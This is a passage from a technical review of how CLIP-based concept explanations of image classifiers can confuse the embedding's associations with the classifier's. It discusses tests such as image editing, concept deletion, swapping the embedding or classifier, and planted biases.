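Each term is one concept's contribution, which is large if both the image and the class name match the concept strongly. For ImageNet, Ozdemir and colleagues take 4,751 phrases from LF-CBM's list, which GPT-3 wrote from the class names. Each column starts as CLIP's text embedding of one phrase. Training then balances a reconstruction loss, which keeps EZPC's distribution over the classes close to CLIP's, against a matching loss, which keeps each column close to its phrase's embedding.

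Ozdemir and colleagues call EZPC's explanations faithful by construction because the contributions add up to the score. This is true of EZPC's own score, but EZPC and CLIP sometimes predict different classes. They predicted the same class for 92.9% of images on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but for only 72.4% on the full set of 1,000 classes. For the other 27.6% of images in the full set, EZPC's explanations are of predictions that CLIP didn't make.

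The predictions do not determine which phrase names which column. Swapping the "a hammock" column with the "a beach" column would leave every prediction the same but exchange their contributions. Only the matching loss ties a column to its phrase. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave the reconstruction loss 100 times as much weight, accuracy rose by about one point, but unrelated concepts appeared in the explanations. Without training, every column was exactly its phrase's embedding and accuracy was close to zero, so the columns have to move away from those embeddings for the method to work.

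The columns move quite far during training. Afterward, a column has an average cosine of 0.65 with the embedding of its own phrase, which Ozdemir and colleagues take as a sign that the concepts keep their meaning. However, the original embeddings of two different phrases have an average cosine of 0.69, since CLIP's text embeddings all point in broadly similar directions. A column could still be closer to its own phrase than to any other, but the average of 0.65 doesn't show that it is. The pictures are better evidence, since those that scored highest on "large wings" were birds and those that scored highest on "large buildings" showed architecture.

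To test whether the concepts cause the predictions, Ozdemir and colleagues subtracted the ten largest contributions from the score of the predicted class. This changed the prediction for 16.9% of 5,000 images, compared with 1.4% when they subtracted ten random contributions. They conclude that CLIP causally uses the concepts. But the score is the sum of the contributions, so subtracting the largest ones has to lower it the most. The test changes nothing in the image or inside CLIP, and its result would be the same if the concepts had the wrong names.

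The supplement to *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* shows further associations, such as "a person feeding the duck" for a drake and "a dingo fence" for a wallaby. GPT-3 probably wrote the second phrase for "dingo", another ImageNet class, and both animals live in Australia. CLIP may well use the association between wallabies and Australia. The association could also come from the class name alone, because each contribution is an image score multiplied by a class-name score, so a phrase close to the word "wallaby" can rank high with only a moderate match to the picture.

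### Scores for parts that are out of sight

For models that use CLIP's scores as concepts, it matters more in practice whether a score shows that the concept is in the picture. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with parts such as a fox's tail, a bird's beak or a building's dome. For each part, it compared three groups of images: images of a class that normally has the part, with the part visible; images of the same class with the part out of sight; and images of another class that lacks the part. The images came from ImageNet, the bird dataset CUB, and MonumAI, a dataset of architectural styles.

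| Dataset | Average score, part visible | Same class, part out of sight | Other class | How often images without the part scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The last column compares the average scores of random samples from the first two groups, so a useless score would give 50%. On ImageNet, hiding the part lowers the average score by 0.17, and changing the class lowers it by another 4.36. CLIP's score for "tail" therefore depends heavily on whether the picture shows the kind of animal that has a tail, but almost not at all on whether the tail is in the picture.

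The comparison probably makes CLIP look somewhat worse than it is. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the images without the part include many more close-ups, which tend to raise the scores. For example, a close-up of a fox's face hides the tail but fills the frame with the animal. A bottleneck model would still receive the same scores for these photographs, so its explanation could name a tail that isn't visible.

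Their remedy, CHILI, tries to separate evidence from the object itself from evidence in its surroundings. CLIP's image encoder is here a vision transformer, which contains many small units called attention heads. Each head combines information from the patches of the image and adds a vector to the image embedding. Since the CLIP score is a dot product, one can split it into the contributions $A_{i,l,h}$ that head $h$ in layer $l$ takes from patch $i$, plus a remainder $\epsilon$:

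$$S = \sum_{l,h,i} A_{i,l,h} + \epsilon.$$

Kazmierczak and colleagues then check how well each head's contributions line up with the concept. They use images in which the concept's outline is known, mark the patches where the head contributes more than average, and compute the overlap with the outline, $\text{IoU}$, which is the shared area divided by the total area of the two regions. The weight of the head is the average

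$$w_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - e^{-\alpha\,\text{IoU}}\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. After a filter has removed isolated peaks, a fraction $w_{l,h}$ of the head's contributions counts as "object" and the rest as "context". The bottleneck model then uses only the object part of each score.

CHILI helps, but not much. The AUC measures how well the scores separate images with the part from images of the same class without it. It is the probability that a random image with the part scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. CHILI raised the AUC from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. Classification accuracy fell slightly, by 0.75 points on ImageNet, 0.33 on MonumAI and 0.15 on CUB.

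Kazmierczak and colleagues say the loss on CUB is small because the classifier relies mainly on the birds themselves. The low AUC suggests a less favourable explanation, that the object scores still contain most of the old information about the class. CHILI assigns a weight to a whole head, so a head that usually focuses on the object keeps its weight even in an image where it responds to something else.

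The method also suits "tail" better than "pet" or "cuddly", which have no outline to compare with. One could still apply weights learned from other concepts to "pet", but these weights favour heads that focus on the animal. They would therefore keep the part of the "pet" score that comes from a dog's body and be more likely to remove the sofa's contribution, even though the sofa is better evidence that the dog is a pet.

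### CLIP's labels and experts' labels

CHILI's tests cover only visible parts. Debole and colleagues compared CLIP's concept labels with human ones for a wider range of concepts, including colours, shapes and facial features. They used Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes of simple objects), CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and CUB. For each dataset, they gave every model the same list of concepts that the human annotators had used, so that poor phrases from a language model would not affect the comparison.

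The table gives the precision of CLIP's labels (the share of concepts it marks that are present), their recall (the share of present concepts that it marks), and the results of two models trained on the three datasets. One model learned its concepts from the human labels and the other, LF-CBM, learned them from CLIP. The class score is the F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

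| Dataset | CLIP's labels: precision, recall | Class F1: human labels, LF-CBM | Concept AUC: human labels, LF-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.31 |
| CelebA | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.95, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.41 |
| CUB | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.91, 0.25 |

LF-CBM predicted the classes about as well as the model with human labels, but its concepts were much worse, so checking only the class predictions would not have revealed the problem. On CelebA, where the task was to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes, LF-CBM predicted gender better than that model did, but the attributes far worse.

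The concept AUCs are hard to interpret. A value of 0.25 would mean that the scores usually rank images without a concept above images with it, so reversing every score would give 0.75. Debole and colleagues attribute the low values to CLIP's poor labels, which would explain values near 0.5 but not values so far below it. They may have rescaled the AUC so that chance is zero. The large gap between the two models is safer evidence than the exact numbers.

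Debole and colleagues also measured leakage, a term that researchers on concept bottlenecks use differently from this report. In their sense, leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information about the class that the concept's name doesn't suggest, for example when a "pet" score responds to dog bodies. To measure it, Debole and colleagues started with the concepts least related to the class and checked whether a model's scores for those concepts predicted the class better than the human labels did. On a scale from 0 to 1, LF-CBM had a leakage of 0.64 on Shapes3d and 0.53 on CelebA, compared with 0.18 and 0.41 for the model with human labels. On CUB, LF-CBM had almost none (0.01), while the other model had 0.10. Leakage can therefore occur even with human labels, and using CLIP's labels doesn't always increase it.

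Other vision-language models sometimes label images much better than CLIP does. Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around objects described in text, reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 on CUB, and a bottleneck model trained on those labels had a concept AUC of 0.79. On CelebA, however, its labels were slightly worse than CLIP's. Debole and colleagues suspect that Shapes3d was difficult for all the models because its artificial images differ from their training data. CLIP surely encountered plenty of cubes and colours in its captions, so its poor results on Shapes3d are weak evidence of how it labels ordinary photographs.

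### Finding the features first and naming them later

In a label-free model, the phrase comes first and defines the score. Rao and colleagues reverse the order. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of vectors and rewrites each CLIP image embedding as a sum of a few of them. For one CLIP model, the dictionary has 8,192 vectors, and training it needs no captions. Each vector $p_c$ then gets a name from a vocabulary $V$ of the 20,000 most frequent English words, namely the word whose text embedding is most similar to it:

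$$\text{name}(c) = \arg\max_{v \in V}\ \cos\big(p_c, E_T(v)\big).$$

A linear layer predicts the class from how strongly each vector is present. With the same CLIP model, this method reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.4% for LF-CBM.

The classifier does not use the names to compute its predictions, so a different vocabulary could change every word in an explanation without changing any prediction. An association from CLIP's text encoder can therefore give a sound feature the wrong name.

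For the class "cliff", the top concepts include "gibraltar" and "montserrat". Rao and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned to associate these places with cliffs. The classifier probably doesn't recognise Gibraltar, though. The feature may respond to any large rock above the sea, and a vocabulary of single words has no better name for it. An experiment with two features that were both named "bridges" supports this reading. Rao and colleagues changed the vocabulary but kept the features the same. When they removed "bridges", the features became "prague" and "lisbon", cities known for an arch bridge and a suspension bridge. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" instead, the features got those names.

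Some errors may lie in the features themselves rather than in their names. When the model mistook a bus station for an airport terminal, "plane" was among the top concepts, although the picture shows no plane. When it mistook a lagoon for a lake, the top concept was "canoeing", although the picture shows no canoe. A better vocabulary might correctly name these features "departure hall" and "calm water". Alternatively, the features may respond mainly to planes and canoes but also to the places where people photograph them. Rao and colleagues suspect correlations of this second kind and say that they could come from CLIP or from their own model. Looking at what else activates each feature would help to distinguish a wrong name from such a correlation.

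Concept names can be useful even when they are imperfect. Rao and colleagues trained their model on a version of Waterbirds in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, and kept the five most important concepts for each class. For waterbirds, these were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing", the last of which presumably stood for water. They then removed every concept whose name didn't refer to a bird. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land, and from 71.3% to 86.6% for landbirds on water. When they removed the bird concepts instead, both accuracies fell below 29%. The names thus separated the birds from their backgrounds quite well.

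### Words written from the class name

The concept bank, which is the list of candidate phrases, has its own bias because a language model given only the class name describes the typical case. In an example from Gare and colleagues, GPT-3 describes strawberries as red, but every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, is colourless. The error comes from the language model, which generated "red" without any image as input, rather than from CLIP.

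Gare and colleagues tested how much such descriptions help CLIP classify images. A small CLIP model classified 55.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly when the prompt contained only the class name, and 59.5% when it also contained a description. With only the descriptions, accuracy fell to 15.5%. The 15.5% figure is more relevant to a bottleneck model, because such a model scores phrases such as "green leaves" without the class name.

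They then selected descriptions from the same pool by training a linear layer on CLIP's scores for ImageNet's training images and picking the five descriptions with the largest weights for each class. Accuracy without class names rose to 19.4%, and to 23.8% with a larger pool of attributes. The choice of phrases therefore affects accuracy, at least for the one CLIP model in these experiments. Gare and colleagues argue that LF-CBM and LaBo have the same flaw because their phrases also come from class names, but they did not test either model.

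Descriptions can be true and still give low accuracy. "Four legs", for example, is true of a husky but doesn't help distinguish it from a wolf. The strawberry example is less well supported than the general result. On the drawings, the new selection raised accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.6%, and it was based on ordinary photographs, so it couldn't have adapted to the lack of colour. The example gets some support from a separate comparison, in which CLIP's scores rose most between ImageNet and the drawings for words such as "colorless" and "gray" and fell for colours. A selection based on the drawings could therefore probably have avoided "red".

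However, choosing phrases with CLIP replaces the language model's associations with CLIP's, because the images influence the choice only through CLIP's scores. If CLIP associates "cuddly" with dogs strongly enough for the score to help predict the class, this method may select the word, even though a language model prompted for visible features might never have produced it.

A bottleneck model can partly correct a poor list, because its linear layer can give "red" no weight if the training images are drawings, but it can't add a missing word. Suppose a wolf classifier needs to use snow, as in the experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues, but the language model listed only parts of the animal. The linear layer will then use whichever score best tracks snow, perhaps "thick winter coat". The explanation would show a plausible property of wolves and hide the shortcut. A larger bank makes this less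 likely, since some phrase written for another class will probably mention snow, but it also gives CLIP more words to associate with wolves.

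## How to tell the embedding's associations from the classifier's

To find out whether "pet" in the explanation of a husky came from the classifier or the reference embedding, one has to change the classifier, the embedding or the photograph and keep everything else the same. Five tests can help, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Test | What stays the same | Informative result | What it supports |
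|---|---|---|---|
| Add a collar to the photograph | The classifier and the rest of the photograph | The husky score changes | The classifier responds to collars |
| Exchange the reference embedding | The classifier, the concept bank and the images for fitting the alignment map | "Pet" drops out of the list | "Pet" depended on the embedding |
| Exchange the classifier | The embedding, the concept bank and the fitting images | The score of "pet" changes | "Pet" reflects some difference between the classifiers |
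| Locate the concept in the photograph | Everything | The concept has a definite place, such as the dog's neck | The word corresponds to something visible |
| Plant a bias in the training data | The explanation method | The word for the bias appears | The method can detect this kind of bias |

### Changing the photograph

The most direct test is to add a collar to the image and run the classifier again. The test doesn't use CLIP, so CLIP's associations can't affect the result.

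Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure the effect of such a change with a spurious score. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the classifier predicts for image $x$, and $x_{+c}$ the same image with cue $c$ added. The score for class $j$ is

$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = P\big[f(x_{+c}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big].$$

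To test whether the classifier associates collars with the class "husky", one can take photographs that it doesn't label "husky", add a collar to each, and count how many it then labels "husky". This count detects only cues strong enough to override the rest of the picture. A collar might change the label from "wolf" to "husky" in close cases but never from "cat" to "husky", so the average change in the classifier's husky score is a more sensitive measure.

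Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, ran a test of this kind with generated pictures. They trained a linear layer on CLIP's image embeddings to classify ImageNet photographs, and their method, BEE, identified "firemen" as a concept that biases the classifier towards "fire truck". They then generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen but no fire truck, and checked them by hand. Adding the firemen lowered accuracy from 100% to 5.3%, and the classifier labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen "fire truck".

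The same pictures also misled ImageNet classifiers that don't use CLIP. The accuracy of one ResNet-50 fell from 100% to 30.1%. With different trained weights, the same network's accuracy fell only to 80.1%, so an explanation that gave "firemen" the same importance for both versions would be wrong about at least one of them.

The firemen result is convincing because nearly all the errors went to one class. Crowding in the picture might explain why a classifier missed the peafowl, but not why it chose "fire truck". The evidence for the concept "shrimp" is weaker. Putting shrimp and pasta near a Bernese mountain dog lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%, but the classifier labelled only 37.2% of the pictures "American lobster", the class that BEE had predicted. More than half went to other classes, perhaps because of the pasta. The choice of generator also matters. On 20 pictures of a peafowl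 and a firefighter made with ChatGPT-4o, accuracy was 50%.

"Pet" is harder to test because one cannot edit ownership into a photograph, only things associated with it, such as a collar, a lead or a sofa. If none of these changes the score, the classifier may still respond to an untested cue, such as a groomed coat. If the collar does change the score, replacing it with a scarf of the same size and colour would show whether any band around the neck has the same effect.

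A positive result also doesn't vindicate the explanation method, which may have been right only by luck.

### Generating pictures that excite the classifier

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) requires neither a list of the cues beforehand nor the classifier's training images. A language model fills the blanks in a prompt, the image generator Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the classifier scores the picture. The method adjusts the language model's input to minimise $-\log n$, where $n$ is the probability the classifier gives the target class. A vision-language model then captions 50 such pictures and writes a report on what they have in common.

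Carnemolla and colleagues compared these prompts with plain class names on 30 ImageNet classes, making 100 pictures per class. For the 15 classes where the relevant features were spurious, an average of 63.0 of DEXTER's pictures activated the class, against 43.1 with the class name. For the other 15, which had genuine features, the averages were almost equal, at 87.9 and 86.4. This suggests that DEXTER finds cues missing from the class name. However, results for the spurious classes varied widely, with standard deviations above 30, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

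CLIP still affects which images a prompt produces, because Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder. The prompt "pet" may produce a husky on a sofa, and the classifier may respond only to the husky. The explanation then attributes the response to "pet" when the dog's body caused it, much as a list of concept scores does.

Carnemolla and colleagues partly address this problem. They added the most prominent cue from each report to the prompt and found that the classifier's response increased. This test works well for "collar" if the dog otherwise stays the same, but adding "pet" could also change the breed, the pose and the room.

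### Deleting a concept from the features

Editing photographs takes a lot of work, so many researchers delete the concept's vector from the classifier's features instead. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to search for two kinds of explanation. A set of concepts is an abductive explanation if deleting all the other concepts leaves the prediction unchanged, and a contrastive explanation if deleting the set changes the prediction. In both cases the set must be minimal, meaning that it would no longer qualify if any concept were left out.

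One method converts the features of a network such as ResNet18 or VGG19 into CLIP's space, deletes the vector for a concept there, converts the result back and runs the rest of the classifier. The classifier itself makes the new prediction, but this doesn't settle whether it uses the concept, because the deleted vector may overlap with the direction that the classifier uses for the class.

The earlier example with three features (body shape, pet surroundings and coat) shows how this happens. The weights for "husky" are $w = (2, 0, 1)$, and the vector for "pet" is $p = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$. Take a husky in the snow, with features $z = (1, 0, 1)$ and a score of 3. Deleting "pet" gives

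$$z' = z - (z \cdot p)\,p = (0.36,\ -0.48,\ 1),$$

which has a score of 1.72. The photograph contains no sofa or collar, and the classifier gives pet surroundings no weight, yet the score falls by 1.28. In general, it falls by $(z \cdot p)(w \cdot p)$, so deletion has no effect only if the concept's vector is perpendicular to the features or to the class weights. If "wolf" had a score of 2 after the deletion, the prediction would change from "husky" to "wolf", and "pet" would count as a contrastive explanation.

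One of the deletion methods that Canizales and colleagues test can avoid this error. It sets the scores of the deleted concepts to zero, keeps the scores of all other concepts in the bank, and otherwise changes the features as little as possible. Let the columns of $C$ be the concept vectors and let $t$ contain the desired scores. Then

$$z' = z - C\,G^{+}\big(C^\top z - t\big), \qquad G = C^\top C,$$

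where $G^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $G$. If the bank contains only "pet", the result is the same as before. If it also contains "dog body", with the vector $(1, 0, 0)$, the new features are $(1, -1.33, 1)$ and the husky score stays at 3. The test then gives the right answer, but only because the bank happens to include a phrase for what "pet" overlaps with. A value of −1.33 for pet surroundings may also be one that no photograph produces, and a more complicated classifier could respond to it unpredictably.

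Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one concept can, in practice, change the strength of others. One of their methods first rewrites the embedding as a short list of concepts, and with VGG19 this step often changed the prediction even when they deleted nothing. Every deletion test therefore needs a control run that sends the features through the whole procedure without removing anything. They run this control and keep only the images whose prediction stays the same.

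The deletion method above also yielded an average of 43 to 548 abductive explanations per image, depending on the search procedure, for photographs of cars that ResNet18 classified correctly. If "pet" appeared in only one explanation out of hundreds, it would mean little. Canizales and colleagues therefore count how many images share each explanation. This removes accidents that affect single images, but it would not remove a leak that affected every photograph of a dog.

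### Exchanging the reference embedding

An analyst can test whether the word "pet" in an explanation depends on CLIP by replacing CLIP with another embedding. If the word disappears, it depended on CLIP. If it stays, the result is less informative, because the word could come from the classifier or from an association that both embeddings share.

The comparison is fair only if the analyst fits both alignment maps on the same images. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations of the same classifier change with the probe dataset, the images from which a method learns its concepts. If the analyst changed both the images and the embedding, they couldn't tell which change had removed the word from the explanation.

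*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) tests whether its results depend on the choice of CLIP model, although its method audits image datasets, not classifiers. The method extracts concepts from CLIP's image encoder with a sparse autoencoder and uses a score to separate concepts that belong to a class from those that merely accompany it. The score was recomputed with CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data, LAION-2B and DataComp, and the results agreed closely on which concepts belonged to a class. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.875, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

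The agreement among the three models shows that the results don't depend on the quirks of one model, but the results could still be biased, since all three models learned from captions on the web. If people write "cuddly" about dogs in all three corpora, the models will agree on "cuddly". The scores also varied more across the models than the kappa suggests. Their standard deviation was 0.110, while the average scores of the two kinds of concept differ by only 0.14.

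Choi and Lim also argue that their score is robust to CLIP's bias because it uses relative changes in similarity. Let $P(x)$ be the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the class name, $x_{-c}$ the image with the region of concept $c$ blanked out, and $x_c$ the image with only that region left. The score is the average over images of

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P(x)}{P(x_{-c})} + \frac{P(x_c)}{P(x)}\right].$$

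The left ratio is high if the class name fits the image less well without the concept, and the right ratio is high if the concept alone is nearly enough for the class name to fit.

One test of the score used 100 albatrosses, each cut out and pasted onto an ocean and a forest. The images' average similarity to "albatross" was 0.281 on the ocean and 0.252 in the forest, so CLIP associates albatrosses with the sea. The score still separated the bird from its background: it was 1.05 to 1.15 for "seabird" and 0.83 to 0.88 for "ocean".

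But taking relative changes doesn't remove the association. If blanking out the ocean had the same effect as replacing it with forest, the left ratio for "ocean" would be $0.281 / 0.252 \approx 1.12$, which would count in favour of "ocean". Its overall score is low presumably because CLIP's embedding of an empty sea is not very similar to that of an albatross. The method therefore works when the animal affects the similarity more than its surroundings do, and it can't test "pet", which has no region to blank out.

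A more useful replacement would have different sources of error. SigLIP was biased toward affectionate descriptions of Chihuahuas and CLIP wasn't, so replacing SigLIP with CLIP might remove "loyal" from a list. A concept vector built from photographs of the same dogs with and without collars would be better still, because it wouldn't depend on captions.

An analyst can also look for doubtful associations inside the embedding before using it. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) attributes CLIP's predictions to components within CLIP. This can help the analyst decide which words to distrust, but it doesn't show which cues a separate classifier uses.

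### Exchanging the classifier

The simplest replacement for a classifier is the same network with random weights. If a word still ranks high after this swap, that ranking can't reflect anything the original classifier learned. This test is good at catching phrases that suit almost any image.

A comparison with a random network would probably miss "pet". The random network's output for "husky" has no particular connection with dogs, so "pet" would drop out of the list, and an analyst might conclude that it came from the trained classifier. But the link from dogs to pets may have come from CLIP, with only the association between "husky" and dogs coming from the classifier.

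A better replacement is a classifier that learned to recognise huskies from photographs of them without collars on plain backgrounds, so it could not learn pet surroundings. If "pet" scores just as high for this classifier as for the original, the original's score is not evidence that it uses those surroundings. If "pet" scores lower, the surroundings may explain the difference, but retraining can also change how much a classifier relies on body shape.

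BEE invites a similar comparison, between a classifier before and after training. Păduraru and colleagues start the linear layer with CLIP's text embedding of each class name. During training, the weights drift away from these embeddings towards whatever helps to predict the labels. Let $w_k$ be the trained weights of class $k$ and $m_c$ the text embedding of concept $c$. After filtering out words related to the classes, BEE ranks the remaining concepts by

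$$s_{k,c} = w_k \cdot m_c - \min_{k'} \, w_{k'} \cdot m_c .$$

Although the paper describes the drift as the source of the information, this formula uses the final weights. Writing $w_k = w_k^0 + \Delta_k$, where $w_k^0$ is the starting vector, gives

$$w_k \cdot m_c = w_k^0 \cdot m_c + \Delta_k \cdot m_c .$$

The first term on the right-hand side is CLIP's own association between the class name and the concept, and only the second term comes from training. Suppose the similarity between "beagle" and "pet" starts at 0.7 and ends at 0.5. Training has moved the class away from "pet", yet the word could still rank near the top. Scoring $\Delta_k$ alone would avoid this. Subtracting the minimum doesn't help, because the lowest value probably belongs to a concept like "lorry", so "pet" would still score high for every breed of dog.

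BEE's words do carry information about the classifier. Păduraru and colleagues trained a classifier on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Penalising reliance on BEE's words raised accuracy on the worst group from 43.2% to 57.9%, while penalising reliance on random words that had passed the same filter raised it only to 46.6%.

Păduraru and colleagues think that the associations BEE finds come more from the dataset than from CLIP, but they say that formally separating the two sources remains an open problem. Their main argument is that the pictures of firemen and shrimp also misled classifiers trained without CLIP. This is good evidence for those concepts because it comes from changing the pictures, but it doesn't cover the many other phrases on BEE's lists, which could include both shortcuts from ImageNet and associations from CLIP.

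They also used BEE with four different embeddings on Waterbirds. The classifier is a linear layer on top of the embedding, so each new embedding also produced a new classifier, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference embedding.

### Finding the concept in the picture

Some methods map where a concept appears in the photograph. If the map for "collar" highlights the area around the dog's neck, the word at least corresponds to something there.

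When a map shows no location for a concept, how much that means depends on the map's accuracy. Choi and Lim compared their concept maps with human outlines of 150 kinds of object and region in 2,000 photographs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their maps scored 0.399, compared with 0.302 and 0.098 for maps from two vision-language models. The maps divide each photograph into only 16 by 16 squares, so they work worst for small objects, and a collar could easily be too small to locate.

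"Pet" doesn't correspond to a particular region of an image, so the location of a map cannot confirm that the classifier uses the concept. The same difficulty arose with CHILI. If CLIP associates "pet" with dog bodies, the map would probably cover the whole dog, but a classifier that recognises pets by their grooming could produce the same map.

A sharp map around a collar also doesn't show that the classifier uses the collar, since the classifier's features may encode things that its final layer doesn't use. The map is most useful for deciding what to edit. One can blank out the region and measure the change in the output of the classifier being explained. ConceptScope instead measures the change in CLIP's similarity.

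ConceptScope offers indirect evidence about classifiers. Choi and Lim grouped ImageNet's test photographs by whether the class's features and its usual surroundings were each prominent, and ran 34 classifiers on each group. Accuracy was highest when both were prominent and lowest when neither was. Among photographs with prominent class features, the classifiers did better when the usual surroundings were prominent too. But the groups contained different photographs, and those with unusual surroundings may also have unusual poses or distances, which could themselves lower accuracy.

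On COCO, ConceptScope also linked dogs with couches and living rooms. A classifier trained on such photographs could learn pet surroundings as a shortcut, so "pet" isn't necessarily a leak from the embedding. Dataset counts aren't enough to determine whether a particular classifier learned that shortcut.

### When CLIP is the judge

Researchers often evaluate an explanation by the CLIP similarity between its words and the image. This is circular if the words also came from CLIP. CLIP's score for a word on a picture of a dog can be treated, for simplicity, as the sum of how clearly the picture shows the property the word names and how strongly captions associate the word with dogs.

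| Word | Visible in the picture | Association from captions | CLIP's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short muzzle" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "cuddly" | 1 | 3 | 4 |

An explanation method that uses CLIP will choose "cuddly", and an evaluation that uses CLIP will score this choice 4. A corrected method that chose "short muzzle" would score 3, so the correction would look like a loss of quality. Evaluating with a different CLIP-style model helps only to the extent that its associations differ from CLIP's.

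Even a judge without this bias could show only that a word describes the picture accurately, not that the classifier uses a cue for that word.

Choi and Lim report both circular and independent evidence. They found a correlation of 0.71 between their concept activations and CLIP's similarity scores for the matching labels, which they treat as a stand-in for the truth. Since the activations also come from CLIP, this mostly shows that two ways of reading CLIP agree. Their comparison with the annotations of six datasets is better evidence, and there the activations reached an average F1 of 0.72, against 0.58 for captions from the better of two vision-language models.

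Carnemolla and colleagues similarly use a CLIP-based measure to rate pictures from a generator that takes its instructions from CLIP's text encoder.

### Planting a known bias

A planted bias gives the evaluation a correct answer that doesn't depend on CLIP or on anyone's judgement of the words. Adebayo and colleagues tied one of three artificial cues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to a single class in photographs of dogs and X-rays of hands and knees. They counted a classifier as biased if its spurious score for a cue was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class. They then tested concept activation vectors, methods that highlight pixels, and a method that lists influential training images.

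The pixel and concept methods could detect the tag and the stripes when the analyst knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blur. When the analyst didn't know the cue and had only ordinary images, explanations of biased and normal classifiers were too similar for any method to detect the bias reliably. The pixel methods also sometimes pointed to a cue in classifiers that didn't use it.

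Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped participants who hadn't heard about the planted cue. Among those who had, only the concept method helped, and only when the cue was visible.

Later work has partly answered the objection about unknown cues. An analyst no longer has to guess the right concept, because CLIP can score thousands of phrases. Nicolson's success in the 2024 competition shows that this can work, at least when there is a normal classifier for comparison. BEE's list for ImageNet had 368,170 phrases after filtering, and DEXTER generates its own prompts.

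However, the longer list makes false alarms more likely. If one phrase in a thousand ranked high only because of an association in CLIP, BEE's bank would contain about 368 such phrases. BEE can also still miss pixel-level details, which Păduraru and colleagues note can disappear in an embedding that mainly captures meaning.

ConceptScope found planted biases more often than earlier methods. It was tested on NICO++, a dataset that researchers can arrange so that each class usually appears in a particular setting. About 73% to 74% of the top ten images ConceptScope retrieved contained the right setting, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. But these biases were in the data, and ConceptScope doesn't examine whether a classifier learned them.

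DEXTER does examine a classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues trained one to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using data with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other, and trained another on balanced data. People rated DEXTER's reports on the biased classifier an average of 4.20 out of 5 for one age group and 4.10 for the other, compared with 3.89 and 3.88 for the balanced classifier. But the participants already knew about the biases in the data, so their ratings don't show that someone unaware of the biases would have found them. The study therefore doesn't answer the most troubling result of Adebayo and colleagues.

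To test "pet" this way, one could train one set of husky classifiers on data where only huskies wear collars and another on data where collars are equally common in every class. Spurious scores would confirm which classifiers had learned the shortcut. The explanation method would then produce lists for both sets without access to that information.

To judge whether "pet" indicates that a classifier uses collars, an analyst needs to know how often the method lists the word for classifiers that don't. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a new husky classifier uses collars, and the method lists "pet" for 90% of the classifiers that do. If it also lists "pet" for 60% of those that don't, seeing the word raises the probability only to 27%. If it lists "pet" for only 5% of them, the probability rises to 82%. The X-ray experiment couldn't provide these rates because it had only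 one biased classifier and one standard one.

These rates would still depend on the bias the researchers chose. A collar on every husky is a much stronger signal than collars that are only slightly more common on huskies than on wolves, so a method could detect the planted shortcut reliably and miss a natural one. "Pet" could also appear less often for the clean classifiers than it would in ordinary use, if the balanced photographs contain fewer sofas and gardens than typical training photographs.

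## Removing associations from the embedding

If CLIP would supply the word "pet" for any dog classifier, one remedy is to change CLIP's embedding before using it to explain a classifier. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, mostly to make CLIP itself a fairer or more reliable classifier.

### Projecting out a direction

The basic operation is orthogonal projection, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used in 2016 to remove gender from word embeddings. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, applied it to CLIP. They describe the unwanted attribute in a few prompts, such as "This is a picture of a forest" for land backgrounds, and embed them with CLIP's text encoder. If the columns of $A$ are the resulting vectors, the projection matrix is

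$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top .$$

Multiplying a text embedding $z$ by $P_0$ removes everything in $z$ that a combination of those vectors could produce. For a single unwanted direction $a$ of length 1, this is

$$P_0 z = z - (z \cdot a)\,a .$$

Chuang and colleagues apply this to the embeddings of the class names and leave the image encoder unchanged. The method needs no training or labelled images.

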